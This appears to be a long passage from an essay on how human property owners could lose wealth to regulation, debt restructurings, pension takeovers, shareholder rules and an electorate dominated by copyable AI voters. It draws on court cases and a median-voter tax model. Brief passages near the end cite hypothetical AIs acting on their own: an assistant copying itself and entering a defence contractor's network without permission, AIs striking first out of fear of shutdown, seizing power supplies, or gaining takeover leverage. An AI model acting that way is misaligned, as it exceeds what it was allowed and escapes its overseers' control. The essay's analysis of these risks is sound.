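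Laws against discrimination would probably not protect owners from such regulation, because they mostly compare how a rule affects different groups of people, and here the rule would favour machines over everybody.

Several moderate rules can also add up to a large loss. If five successive rules each remove 30 per cent of a property's remaining value, the owner keeps 17 per cent of the original value. In the example holding, the 30 units of land and housing would shrink to 5. None of these rules comes close to causing a total loss on its own, and American courts have upheld larger losses from a single rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard whose owner valued the land at $800,000 for making bricks and about $60,000 for anything else.

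Earlier rules can weaken an owner's claim against later ones. Blevins found that state courts expect owners to foresee tighter regulation but not to hope for its repeal. According to the *Penn Central* page of the property law blog Inverse Condemnation, Ohio's supreme court ruled in April 2026 against a company that had to shut down a waste-water well after earthquakes, partly because the company knew it was entering a heavily regulated business. After four rules, a government could argue that anyone who still owned land should have expected a fifth.

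### Why governments can't pay for every loss

Most regulation lowers the value of somebody's property. A ban on lead paint hurts the owner of a paint factory, and a speed limit hurts the owner of a roadside hotel if drivers choose another route. Holmes ruled for the coal company but accepted that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every such change. *Should Decreases in Property Value Caused by Regulations Be Compensated* (2024) adds that some uses of government power, such as taxation and welfare laws, never require compensation, because paying it would often defeat their purpose.

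Many rules also benefit the people they burden. Suppose a height limit costs each of 1,000 owners 5 units in lost building rights but gives each of them light and quiet worth 8 units. Holmes called this kind of mutual benefit an "average reciprocity of advantage". If the city paid the owners 5,000 units in compensation, it would have to tax roughly the same people to raise the money. Owners also keep most of the gain when a new railway or a zoning change makes their land more valuable, so full compensation would make taxpayers cover owners' losses while getting little of their gains.

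The rules that only machines could meet might have strong justifications too. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If machines could prevent most of those deaths, banning human drivers would be an ordinary safety measure, and it would mostly benefit people. A looser limit on heat might be worth accepting if the extra computing produced cheap medicine. A requirement to compensate every driver and every household affected by the heat might prevent both changes.

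Mutual benefit could help distinguish these rules from hostile ones, which would burden people without giving them much in return. But Brandeis argued that a state doesn't need to provide that benefit when it protects the public from harm, and courts have often agreed. The test then depends on what counts as harm, which legislatures mostly decide. A fixed threshold wouldn't settle the matter either. If the state owed compensation for any loss above 50 per cent, a legislature could pass two rules that each took 40 per cent of the remaining value, leaving the owner with 36 per cent of the original. *Per Se Non-Takings* makes the related point that clear rules don't necessarily protect owners better than flexible standards.

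In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court unanimously held that when two kinds of property can't exist side by side, a state may destroy one to save the other if its legislature considers the other more valuable to the public. Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple trees. Apples were a major industry and the cedars were mostly ornamental, so the state ordered owners to cut down infected cedars near orchards and paid them nothing for the trees' value. A legislature that valued computing more than houses could use the same argument, and judges would have to decide whether value to the public still meant value to people.

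## Changing the rules of ownership, repayment and compensation

Bonds, shares and pensions consist almost entirely of legal terms, such as when a debtor must pay, who may alter the contract and what the state owes if it takes the property. A legislature can change those terms after people have acquired these assets. It can also let a majority of owners change the terms for all of them, including those who vote against the change.

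### Greece and the two-thirds vote

At the start of 2012, private investors held about €200 billion of Greek bonds that Greece could not repay in full. Greek law governed about €177 billion of them, and reducing the payments on these required every holder's consent. On 23 February, parliament passed a law that made a vote to reduce payments binding on all holders if at least half of the total face value took part and two-thirds of that share voted in favour. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, point out that Greece could have legislated lower payments directly, but that investors might then have challenged the law as expropriation.

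The law pooled all the Greek-law bonds for the vote. If only half the bonds had been voted, holders of a third of the total could have bound everyone. If all had been voted, opponents would have needed more than €59 billion of bonds to block the deal, and they had two weeks to organise. Holders of 82.5 per cent accepted, and the rest had to take the same terms.

For every €100 of old bonds, investors received €15 in short-term notes from a European rescue fund and €31.50 in new Greek bonds maturing between 2023 and 2042. The face value fell by 53.5 per cent. Taking into account the low interest and the long wait for repayment, Zettelmeyer and colleagues put the loss higher, at 59 to 65 per cent of what the old payments were worth at the time. Everyone got the same package, so people whose bonds were due within a year lost 75 per cent or more, while those whose bonds ran past 2025 lost less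 than half.

The bondholders who voted had different interests. Banks and other large institutions held up to 60 per cent of the debt, and their governments and regulators could press them to accept. The state also gave Greek banks new capital that made up for their losses on the bonds, but Greek pension funds received no such compensation. The European Central Bank, the largest single holder, had already swapped its €42.7 billion of bonds for new ones that were exempt from the deal. A majority vote protects the minority only to the extent that the majority expects to bear the same loss. If AI-run funds held two-thirds of some class of bonds and stood to gain elsewhere from a cut in their value, human holders could lose the vote even though the rules treated every euro of debt equally.

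Some 6,320 Greeks who had refused the exchange took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. They held between €10,000 and €1.51 million each, and officials had earlier said that the measures would not affect individuals. The judges accepted that the law had interfered with the bondholders' property but unanimously found no violation, according to the court's press release *The "haircut" on bonds held by individuals* (2016). They measured the loss against the bonds' value in February 2012, when Greece was close to bankruptcy, rather than the sum Greece had promised. They added that unwilling holders could have sold before the deadline, and that an exemption for small investors would have led others to transfer their bonds to exempt holders.

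Measuring the loss against the bonds' market price suits a government that can't pay, but it would be dangerous with one that can. By threatening to pay less, a government lowers the price of its own bonds, which makes the loss look smaller. The bondholders' challenges also failed elsewhere. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) reports that Greece's highest administrative court upheld the exchange as a way to avert insolvency, and that an investment tribunal found the treaty between Slovakia and Greece didn't explicitly protect investments in Greek government debt. Some holders of bonds governed by foreign law avoided the exchange.

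### India's promise to its princes

Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, so people who wanted permanent protection might try to write their income into one. India's 1950 constitution guaranteed yearly payments, called privy purses, to the hereditary princes who still governed much of the country at independence in 1947. The princes had handed over their states in return. By 1970 about 280 of them shared roughly 48 million rupees (about 6 million dollars) a year.

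Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the payments to the princes by amending the constitution, which needed two-thirds of the votes in each house. In September 1970 the upper house voted 149 to 75 for the amendment, one vote short. The next day the president withdrew recognition from the princes one by one. According to the later judgment, available on Casemine, these orders stopped the payments at once. The order for the ruler of Gwalior was a single sentence saying that he would "cease to be recognised".

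On 15 December 1970 the Supreme Court struck down the orders derecognising the princes by nine votes to two. Some members shouted "Shame, shame!" when the Speaker announced the ruling, according to the Lok Sabha's record of the day (1970). In the upper house, a member asked whether the government would now seek a two-thirds vote or dissolve the lower house (Rajya Sabha, *Supreme Court's Judgment on Presidential Order re derecognition of Princes*, 1970). Gandhi dissolved the lower house and called an early election, won a little over two-thirds of the seats in March 1971, and passed the amendment with a two-thirds vote that December.

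Two decades later, in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao v. Union of India* (1993), a former co-ruler of the small state of Kurundwad renewed the princes' case before the Supreme Court of India, arguing that the payments had been the price of giving up his state. By then the court had claimed the power to strike down constitutional amendments, but only those that damaged the constitution's "basic structure". The judges held that the privy purses were not part of it. They said there was at most a moral obligation to pay, which a court could not turn into a legal one. One judge wrote that parliament could always revoke such a guarantee in the public interest, though he conceded that this might undo a fair exchange.

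There was a good case for abolishing the payments, since a poor democracy was paying people for their ancestry, and the princes kept much of their private wealth. The precedent is worrying because the princes had to act first. They had given up their states by 1950 and couldn't take them back, while India had to keep its promise every year. People who gave AIs the vote, or control of the army, in exchange for a guaranteed income would be in the same position. Opponents could end the guarantee once they had two-thirds of the votes, and the people relying on it would have nothing left to withhold.

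### The price of Japanese farmland

A government can compensate owners as the law requires and still pay them very little. During the Allied occupation, Japan passed a land reform law in October 1946, weeks before the capital levy. The state bought all the farmland of landlords who lived elsewhere. In most of the country, it also bought all but about one hectare of the land that resident landlords rented out. It then sold the land it had bought to the tenants.

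The average price for rice paddy was about 760 yen for a tenth of a hectare. Officials calculated it from rents and crop prices that the government already controlled, and didn't raise it when consumer prices rose more than fourfold between 1946 and 1949. In 1939 the price of a tenth of a hectare of paddy would have bought about 31 tonnes of coal, but by 1948 the official price bought about a quarter of a tonne. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 per cent to about 10 per cent.

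Japan's new constitution promised "just compensation", and landlords sued. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against them. The majority held that just compensation meant a reasonable sum based on economic conditions at the time, and that this sum didn't have to match a free market price. Because the state had long restricted land sales, rents and the use of farmland, a low value was reasonable under those restrictions.

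This makes it possible to combine measures that would each do limited damage. Suppose the 30 units of land and housing in the example holding are all farmland. Rent control halves their value to 15 units. The state then buys the land with 15 units of bonds that the owner can't sell, and prices rise fourfold before it repays them. The owner ends up with money worth less than 4 units, although the state has paid all the compensation it owed.

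The reform greatly benefited millions of tenant families, who became owners of the land they worked. The landlords organised and kept lobbying politicians who needed rural votes, and in 1965 parliament granted them a further payment. This lobbying would not have worked for owners whose votes no longer mattered.

### Pension savings that became promises

Several governments have taken over private pension funds and given the members a claim on the state instead. In Argentina, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced in October 2008 that the state would take over the private funds to which millions of workers had to contribute. Congress approved the plan within weeks, by 162 votes to 75 in the lower house and 46 to 18 in the Senate. The funds held assets worth roughly 25 to 30 billion dollars, including shares in many large Argentine companies, so the state also gained votes at those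 companies' meetings. A rule limited its voting power to 5 per cent in each company until the government removed the limit by decree in 2011.

In late 2010 the Hungarian government told about three million members of compulsory private pension funds that they could return to the state system. Anyone who stayed in a private fund would stop building up rights to a state pension, even though their employer would still have to pay into the state system. All but about 100,000 had returned by early 2011, and assets worth roughly a tenth of Hungary's yearly output passed to the state.

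In February 2014 Poland made its private pension funds hand over 51.5 per cent of their assets, about 153 billion zloty, nearly all of it in government bonds. The state cancelled the bonds, which reduced its official debt, and credited the same amount to members' accounts in the public pension system. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld the main parts of the law in 2015. It treated the savings as public money set aside for pensions, which members had never owned the way people own a bank account.

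These members did not lose everything, and some may have gained. Argentina's private funds had charged high fees, the financial crisis was reducing the value of their investments, and the state promised pensions in return. But a legislature can change this promise more easily than it can take shares from a private account. If it raises the pension age by two years for someone who would have drawn a pension for twenty, it removes a tenth of the payments. The 10 units of pension claims in the example holding become 9, although no asset changes owner. The private pensions might also have included shares in AI companies, and the state would then receive the growth of those shares.

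### How controlling shareholders can take value from the rest

The 40 units of shares in the example holding would mostly be small stakes in companies that other people control. In *Tunneling*, Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000) studied tunneling, in which controlling owners move assets and profits out of a company for their own benefit. They argue that much of it is legal, even in rich countries with good courts. In a French case, a family that controlled a company set up a second one that only the family owned. The second company built a warehouse and leased it to the first. A minority shareholder sued and lost because the judges thought the lease had a legitimate business purpose.

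Prices between related companies are hard for outsiders to check. Suppose a listed company would make an annual profit of 100 if it bought computing elsewhere for 30, but it pays its controlling owner's private data centre 60 instead. Its profit falls to 70, and ordinary investors who own 40 per cent of the shares lose 12 a year. A court would have to decide whether the more expensive computing was faster or safer.

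Controlling owners can also issue new shares to themselves. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and ordinary investors own 40 of its 100 shares. If the controlling owners buy 100 new shares at 5 each, the 500 they pay raises the company's value to 1,500, or 7.50 a share, and the ordinary investors' stake falls from 400 to 300. If the new shares cost 10 each, that stake would still be worth 400, but its share of the votes would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. Company lawyers call both cases dilution, but only the first transfers value from the ordinary investors to the controlling owners. Many European countries give existing shareholders the right to buy new shares first, but an owner who lives on dividends may not have the cash and would have to sell the right or let it lapse.

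Software might move value out of a company without help from a human insider. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a company that tells its AI to make a profit, and the AI sets up a separate business based on the company's unregistered inventions and keeps the earnings. Current American law probably wouldn't allow a business with no people in charge. If it did, Fagan would give the new business to the original company, under the same doctrine that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. But if nobody could trace the AI to its creator and it ran on a big cloud provider's servers, he would generally give it to whoever first gained access and took control, so that somebody would be responsible for it and pay its taxes. Shareholders in the original company could then lawfully lose what their company had produced to a faster party.

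A majority can also make the minority sell. In many countries, an owner who reaches 90 or 95 per cent of the shares can force the others to sell at a price that a court can review. In Delaware, where most large American companies have their legal home, a merger can cash out minority shareholders if holders of a majority of the shares approve. In 2013 David Murdock, who ran the fruit company Dole and owned about 40 per cent of it, bought the rest for 13.50 dollars a share. Independent directors approved the price, as did holders of 50.9 per cent of the shares he didn't own. A judge found in 2015 that Murdock's deputy had given those directors false forecasts that made the company look less valuable. Murdock and the deputy had to pay 148 million dollars, or 2.74 dollars a share, so the other shareholders had originally received about a sixth less than they should have.

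An owner who is bought out at a fair price still gets no share of the company's later growth, which is a serious loss if it is one of the few fast-growing companies open to small investors.

### Narrower rights to sue

The Dole shareholders recovered their money through a class action. Few could have afforded to sue alone over $2.74 a share, so the value of minority shareholders' rights depends heavily on the rules for class actions.

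In March 2025 Delaware made these suits harder to win. Previously, its courts would examine the fairness of a deal between a company and its controlling owner unless both the independent directors and a vote of the other shareholders had approved it. Under the new law, one of those approvals is enough for most deals, although a buyout like Dole's still needs both. The law also narrowed the range of company records shareholders can demand to see. It applied to past deals too, unless somebody had sued by 17 February 2025. A shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy argued that the legislature couldn't take powers from the state's business court in this way or wipe out claims that had already arisen. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026 and upheld the law.

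Texas went further the same year by letting companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent of the shares, before suing on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had moved its legal home to Texas, set the minimum at 3 per cent, which was then worth around 30 billion dollars.

Supporters of these laws argue that many suits mostly enriched lawyers, and that Delaware had to act because companies were leaving. As with the land tax, the loss falls on whoever owned the shares when the law changed, since later buyers can pay less for them. A legislature that competes for companies, as Delaware's does, has reason to please whoever decides where a company registers, usually its managers and controlling owners.

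### Owners who do not answer

American states can take property from owners who stop being in contact with the company or broker that holds it. If someone shows no activity on their shares or bank account for a set period, commonly three to five years, the company or broker must hand the property to the state. The state keeps it for the owner, who can claim it back, usually without a time limit. But many states sell shares soon after receiving them and owe the owner only the proceeds.

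Suppose a state sells shares for 100 and their price then grows by 20 per cent a year. An owner who comes forward after ten years gets 100 instead of shares worth 619. The owner has lost 84 per cent of the value, though the state can say that it never took the property for itself.

Unclaimed property laws have a reasonable purpose, since banks would otherwise keep forgotten deposits, and many people do get money back. But states also profit. Delaware has collected hundreds of millions of dollars a year because so many companies are incorporated there. In 2016 the US Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to California's system. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with that decision but wrote that states had been shortening the waiting periods and that the laws might deserve review in a later case.

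A legislature could make the period much shorter. If owners had to answer a notice within thirty days, an AI could reply in seconds, but a person in hospital might miss the deadline and lose a lifetime's investments, even though the rule applied to everyone. An automatic reply service would solve most of this problem if the law accepted its answers as the owner's.

### Complexity and proof of ownership

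In online debates, some people fear that owners could lose their capital without any open seizure, because finances become too complex to follow and ownership too hard to prove. They imagine a few French nobles who, without a revolution, make the kingdom's laws and finances so intricate that the other nobles lose everything by due process. In this view, small investors rely on capital tending to grow, knowing enough to invest sensibly, and being able to defend their stake. AI would probably speed up the growth, and people already know enough to buy a broad fund and hold it. But defending the stake would become harder once AIs could fake any document, voice or video. Someone whose devices had been hacked might see only false reports that their shares had become worthless. More often, the loss would come through an obscure transaction, such as a low takeover bid from a company in which the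 majority owners had also invested. The law forbids much of this, but owners can't use it if they can't establish what happened or prove what they hold.

Proof of share ownership is already less direct than most investors realise. Cede & Co., which acts for the central US securities depository, is the registered owner of most publicly traded American shares, and brokers keep the records of which customers have a claim to them. After the Dole buyout, shareholders filed claims for payment on about 49.2 million shares, although only 36.8 million qualified. Without any forgery, more than one person had a plausible claim to the same share, because traders had sold borrowed shares (short selling) and some trades were still in progress at the time of the buyout.

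Professionals have also lost rights because of complex procedures. The fund manager T. Rowe Price publicly opposed the 2013 buyout of the computer company Dell because it thought the price was too low. But an automated voting system recorded its votes in favour, and a judge ruled in 2016 that T. Rowe Price had therefore lost the right to ask a court for a higher price. If a large investment company with its own lawyers can lose a right this way, most households could too.

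In both cases, though, institutions protected the final owners. T. Rowe Price paid its clients 194 million dollars for the mistake. The Dole judge had the money sent through the depository to the brokers, whose records could show who should get it. Pension funds, insurers and rich families hold their shares through the same system as small investors, so they too would lose if its records failed, and they would pay to repair them. Land registries go further. In England the register itself determines who owns a plot, and the state compensates people who lose by its mistakes. This protects owners well against forgers, but not against a legislature that orders the registrar to change the entry.

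AI could also help owners. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes an argument that assumes everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. A cheap adviser could read every merger notice, check that votes were recorded as intended, answer the state's letters and file every claim. This would probably prevent more losses from confusion than faked documents would cause, as long as the adviser worked for the owner and could check its information directly with the registry. Owners wouldn't need the best AI to notice deadlines, even if companies kept better ones for themselves.

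A good adviser would have been much less help to the princes, the Japanese landlords or the Greek bondholders. They understood what they were losing and went to court, but they had too few votes to prevent the loss.

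## Voting: what an electorate with an AI majority could do

Owners who lose a vote can hope to win a later one, provided the electorate stays much the same. Human electorates change slowly, because a party that wants more supporters has to persuade existing people or wait about eighteen years for children to grow up. If AIs could vote, a party they supported could gain votes by running more AIs.

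### Copying and one person, one vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider software minds with as strong a claim to political rights as people have. Anyone with enough hardware can copy such a mind exactly, and buying more hardware makes sense as long as each copy earns more than it costs to run. These minds could multiply as much within a fraction of a human lifetime as people would in centuries. If every mind had an equal vote, the copies would soon control the government, including welfare payments and property law.

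Suppose a country with 250 million human voters, about as many as the United States, gives the vote to one million AIs, and their number doubles every year. After four years, AIs would cast 6 per cent of the votes in an election. After eight years, there would be 256 million of them, a narrow majority, and after twelve they would cast 94 per cent of the votes. In a scenario from online discussions, 8 billion people no longer work and 8 trillion AIs do everything. At the same pace, one million AIs would grow to 8 trillion in about 23 years. People would then have about one vote in a thousand, or half a seat in a parliament of 500.

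Running copies of an AI costs money, so votes would have a price. If it cost 500 dollars to run an AI long enough to qualify as a voter, ten million votes would cost 5 billion dollars, about a third of what candidates and campaign groups spent on the American federal elections of 2024. Shulman and Bostrom expect that humans who could duplicate themselves would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could "afford to create the largest number of voting-clones". Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

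Copying would also shrink a basic income, which many people would depend on if wages disappeared. A country that divides 5 trillion dollars a year equally among 250 million people pays them 20,000 dollars each. If 256 million AIs also qualify, the same budget pays just under 10,000 dollars each. People could receive even less if the money went where it did the most good, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the money needed to keep a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

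### The tax that the median voter would choose

Economists often study voting on taxes with the model in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981). In this model, the state taxes everyone at the same rate and pays everyone the same sum. Poorer voters want a higher rate than richer ones, so the median voter, who is richer than half of the other voters and poorer than the other half, decides the rate.

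The original model concerns income, but a simple version works for a one-off tax on wealth. Let m be the average wealth per voter, d the median voter's wealth and t the tax rate. The tax takes tm per voter, but some of this goes to waste because owners hide property, move it or neglect it. Suppose the waste is half the square of the rate, multiplied by m. After the tax and the payment, the median voter has

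d(1 − t) + tm − ½t²m

A slightly higher rate costs this voter d for each unit of increase and brings in m − tm. These are equal when

t = 1 − d/m

If AIs are the majority and the median AI owns 60 per cent of average wealth, it prefers a tax rate of 40 per cent. With average wealth at 100 units, the tax takes an average of 40 units per voter, of which 8 are wasted and 32 are paid back to each voter. The median AI goes from 60 units to 68. A person with 100 units ends up with 92, and one with 1,000 ends up with 632. Rich AIs lose as much as equally rich people. If the electorate voted again on what was left, the median AI would have 68 units against an average of 92 and would prefer a rate of only 26 per cent.

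A larger AI majority doesn't necessarily mean a higher tax. Suppose 8 trillion AIs own 1 unit of wealth each and 8 billion people own 100 units each. AIs outvote people a thousand to one, but the average holding is about 1.1 units, so the median AI prefers a tax of 9 per cent. AIs own most of the wealth, so a uniform tax would mostly move it from one AI to another.

The result changes if the legislature can tax one kind of property at a separate rate. Only people need old-age pensions, homes with bedrooms and farmland to grow food. If the median AI owns none of these, d is zero and its preferred rate is 100 per cent. Half the value is wasted at that rate, but the median AI bears none of the cost and collects more than it would at any lower rate. This holds even if some AIs own such property. If 40 per cent of voters owned farmland and the rest had none, the median voter would have none.

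If the model assumed twice as much waste, the preferred rates would fall to 20 per cent for the uniform tax and 50 per cent for the selective one. But owners can't hide land or take it abroad, so a land tax would probably waste less than the model assumes. People would therefore be safer as a tiny minority with a rule that all property must bear the same tax than as a large minority without one.

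The model also leaves out how little each AI would gain. If 8 billion people each owned 100 units of property that no AI owned, and the state took all of it, wasted half and divided the rest among all voters, each voter would receive 0.05 units. Voters in the model vote for any gain, however small. Real majorities often don't bother to pursue such small gains, while the few who would lose everything fight hard. Farmers, for example, are a small minority in most rich countries and still win subsidies that everyone else pays for.

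### What new voters have done before

The model predicts heavy taxes on the rich whenever poor people gain the vote, because the new median voter is poorer than the old one. The evidence is mixed. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, compared countries before and after they became democracies. Taxes rose as a share of the economy, but inequality did not change consistently. They suggest that rich people may keep their influence through lobbying and that the middle class may direct much of the new spending to itself.

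*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that extending the vote did little to raise the top rates of tax. The large increases came with the world wars, especially in countries that conscripted mass armies. Scheve and Stasavage think that voters tax the rich heavily when they believe the state has favoured the rich, and many people thought it unfair that workers had to fight while owners profited from the war. British estate duty fits this pattern. Its top rate was 8 per cent in 1894, ten years after most men had gained the vote, and 40 per cent in 1919. But Britain also tripled its electorate in 1918, so the comparison with countries that stayed out of the wars is needed to separate the effect of war from that of the vote.

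Roemer (1998) offered another explanation in *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*. He imagined one party for the poor and one for the rich. If tax is the only issue and causes no waste, the party of the poor proposes a rate of 100 per cent. But if voters also care strongly about something else, such as religion, both parties have to compete for people with middling religious views. If those people are richer than average, even the party of the poor may propose no tax.

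An AI electorate might likewise care more about rules on copying or access to computing than about human farmland. But Roemer's mechanism protects property only if voters with middling views on the other issue own more than the average amount of the taxed property. An AI with middling views on copying would own no farmland, so it would have no reason to resist a farmland tax. People might still keep their land if no party thought taxing it was worth a campaign.

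New voters have also changed what governments buy. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that local spending on public health rose by about 35 per cent soon after American states gave women the vote, and that fewer children died. If AI voters similarly shifted spending towards their own priorities, tax revenue that now pays for hospitals might go to power stations, and people would be worse off even if tax rates stayed the same.

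The closest cases to a selective tax are countries where a small group owned most of the good land when the majority gained the vote. South Africa held its first election open to all adults in 1994. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, about 8 per cent of the population, still owned 72 per cent of individually owned farmland. In Zimbabwe, the constitution of 1980 restricted forced purchases of land for ten years. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's roughly 4,000 white-owned farms, often violently and against court orders, and in 2005 it amended the constitution to stop owners challenging the seizures in court. The landowners were a small minority in both countries, so the size of the majority can't explain the difference. Zimbabwe's government acted when it had lost a referendum, faced its first serious electoral rival and badly needed something to offer its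 supporters.

### Why AI voters might behave differently

Past extensions of the vote were limited by the number of people already alive. Britain could triple its electorate in 1918, but it couldn't do so again ten years later. An AI electorate could triple every couple of years, so owners could infer little from a moderate tax policy at one election about what the next would bring.

The people who gained the vote in the past also had much in common with those who already had it. Many hoped to buy a house or leave something to their children. Young workers today could vote to take the savings of retired people, but they expect to grow old and most care about their parents. An AI has no old age to save for, so it would need some other reason to respect pensions, such as worry that a later majority of newer AIs would treat it the same way.

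When a poor majority gained the vote, rich people still had the political power that comes with wealth. An AI majority could have that power as well as the votes if AIs also did the work and managed the companies. AIs that did all the work and fought the wars could also use the fairness argument that Scheve and Stasavage describe, by arguing that the state was favouring people who did neither.

These differences make the record less reassuring than it looks. It still suggests that majorities able to take property often don't, and that those that do usually have a particular grievance or need. Whether AIs would vote as a bloc is a separate question, and every calculation so far has allowed for disagreement among them.

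### The present state of the law

No country lets AIs vote, and the American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws against recognising them as persons. Utah's law also denies personhood to bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies and marrying. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" so that they could be liable for damage, but the EU never adopted the idea.

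A legislature could repeal these laws, and Congress could repeal the 1996 statute that bans non-citizens from voting in federal elections. But human voters or their representatives would have to decide to give AIs the vote, because AIs couldn't vote on it.

So far, support for AI rights has mostly concerned property, contracts and survival. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They argue that humans and AIs otherwise each have reason to attack first, because an AI that wants something different from its owner can expect the owner to shut it down. In their view, these rights would reduce the incentive to attack because both sides could gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

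Salib and Goldstein's proposal neither includes votes for AIs nor rules them out, and they say their framework "makes no strong prediction" about political rights. If politics is mainly about dividing government money, people would lose whatever AIs gained by voting, so letting AIs vote would do little to keep the peace. But if AIs couldn't vote, human governments might tax away everything the AIs had gained from their property rights. Salib and Goldstein think this need not happen, because states enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, and rarely tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless. A country that did would lose the benefits of trading with them.

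By the same reasoning, people without influence would be less safe than foreign companies are today. Those companies are protected because they are useful to the host country, whereas people who live off their property do no work. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay useful for a long time, even if AIs were better at every task. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if energy were scarce instead, people would be using up what the AI needed, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve.

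They are more confident that giving AIs rights to reproduce, to self-improve and to privacy would make people less safe. Limiting AI reproduction would also restrain the growth of an AI electorate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise presents a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

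*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes two core rights for advanced AIs, one against deletion and one to own their software and the computing power they need. Sekatskaya calls such AIs digital citizens and would have them pay taxes, but she doesn't list the vote among the core rights. If they later got the vote, the right against deletion would make each new copy a voter whom nobody could lawfully remove. A legislature that had allowed too many copies could stop their number from growing but couldn't reduce it.

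The strongest arguments for AI suffrage are moral. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Rules shape her life, but she can't vote, own property or develop political views, because the company that made her wants to avoid offending customers. The paper argues that this treatment plausibly wrongs her, since a rational agent has a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect it.

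*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) makes a related case that doesn't depend on whether AIs can feel. The philosopher John Rawls held that a person needs a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have both, though they don't think current systems do. They also reject giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, because the two would differ so much in what makes each one individual and what keeps each in existence. A government could therefore accept that an AI was a person and still refuse it an equal vote.

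The public could support or oppose civil rights for AIs. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that friendships and romances with AIs might lead people to support these rights, and that material abundance would make people more generous. They also expected resistance from people who profited from AIs' obedience or feared losing power. People with no wealth or work to protect might have the least reason to resist.

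### How to count AI voters

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, hires other companies' AIs and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the police arrive, some of the AIs no longer exist. The assistant and its copies could be one agent or eighteen, and the hired AIs could be separate agents or parts of a single group.

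That uncertainty makes it hard to know whom to punish. The problem would be worse in an election, because whoever ran the AIs would gain votes by splitting them up before the count. The forum post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's proposals adapt human rights to a world in which the categories underlying those rights won't survive. Voter counting is one example, since an electoral roll depends on each name belonging to one lasting individual.

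Arbel and colleagues propose solving the liability problem with a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. AIs would act for the company using a secure digital certificate, so courts would know which company was responsible. They don't propose that these companies should vote. If the companies could vote, an owner might register a thousand of them. Something similar happened in Newark, Delaware, where a property manager who controlled many companies voted 31 times in one local referendum because companies that owned property could vote. The city later changed its rules.

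A government could also reduce each AI's voting weight. The City of London, the capital's financial district, lets businesses appoint voters in local elections, but gives large firms fewer voters per worker than small ones. A firm with up to nine workers appoints one voter, and a firm with fifty appoints ten. Beyond that, a firm gets only one more voter for every fifty extra workers, so a firm with 1,000 workers appoints 29. The following table applies several possible rules to the country with 250 million human voters and one million AIs, whose number doubles every year.

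| Rule | People's share of votes after 8 years | After 12 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per AI | 49% | 6% | 0.02% |
| One-tenth of a vote per AI | 91% | 38% | 0.2% |
| One vote per 50 AIs | 98% | 75% | 1.2% |
| All AIs together limited to 20% of votes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Copies share the vote of the person who made them | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Counting each AI's vote as a fixed fraction of a human's only delays the AI majority. Counting it as a tenth delays the majority by a little over three years, and counting it as a fiftieth delays it by less than six. A limit on AIs' total share of the vote prevents a majority for as long as the limit stays in force. But even with a fifth of the votes, AIs that all voted the same way could pass a law with the support of 37.5 per cent of human voters. They might win this support by offering poorer people part of what they took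 from richer ones.

The table's last rule resembles a suggestion by Shulman and Bostrom, who say that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Sharing votes would remove the reward for copying, but a company could still design new minds that weren't copies of anyone and claim a vote for each. Any way of creating a new voter that was much faster or cheaper than raising a child would bring the problem back. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest reducing the political power of illegally made copies, so that no one would gain from breaking the law.

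Limits on AI votes also have drawbacks. The forum post *Ideas wanted*, about how democracy could work among human minds copied into software, lists stability as an advantage of democracy, because powerful groups can usually gain power within the system. AIs that did most of the work but could never have more than a fifth of the votes would have less reason to accept that system, and if they were anything like Emma, they would also have a fair complaint.

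Another approach is to check that each voter has a human body. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) examines "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each person who turns up receives one voting credential without having to give a name. Nobody can attend two at the same time, so neither bots nor fake identities can obtain a credential. This keeps software off the roll, but it doesn't show whether the people on it are voting as an AI told them to.

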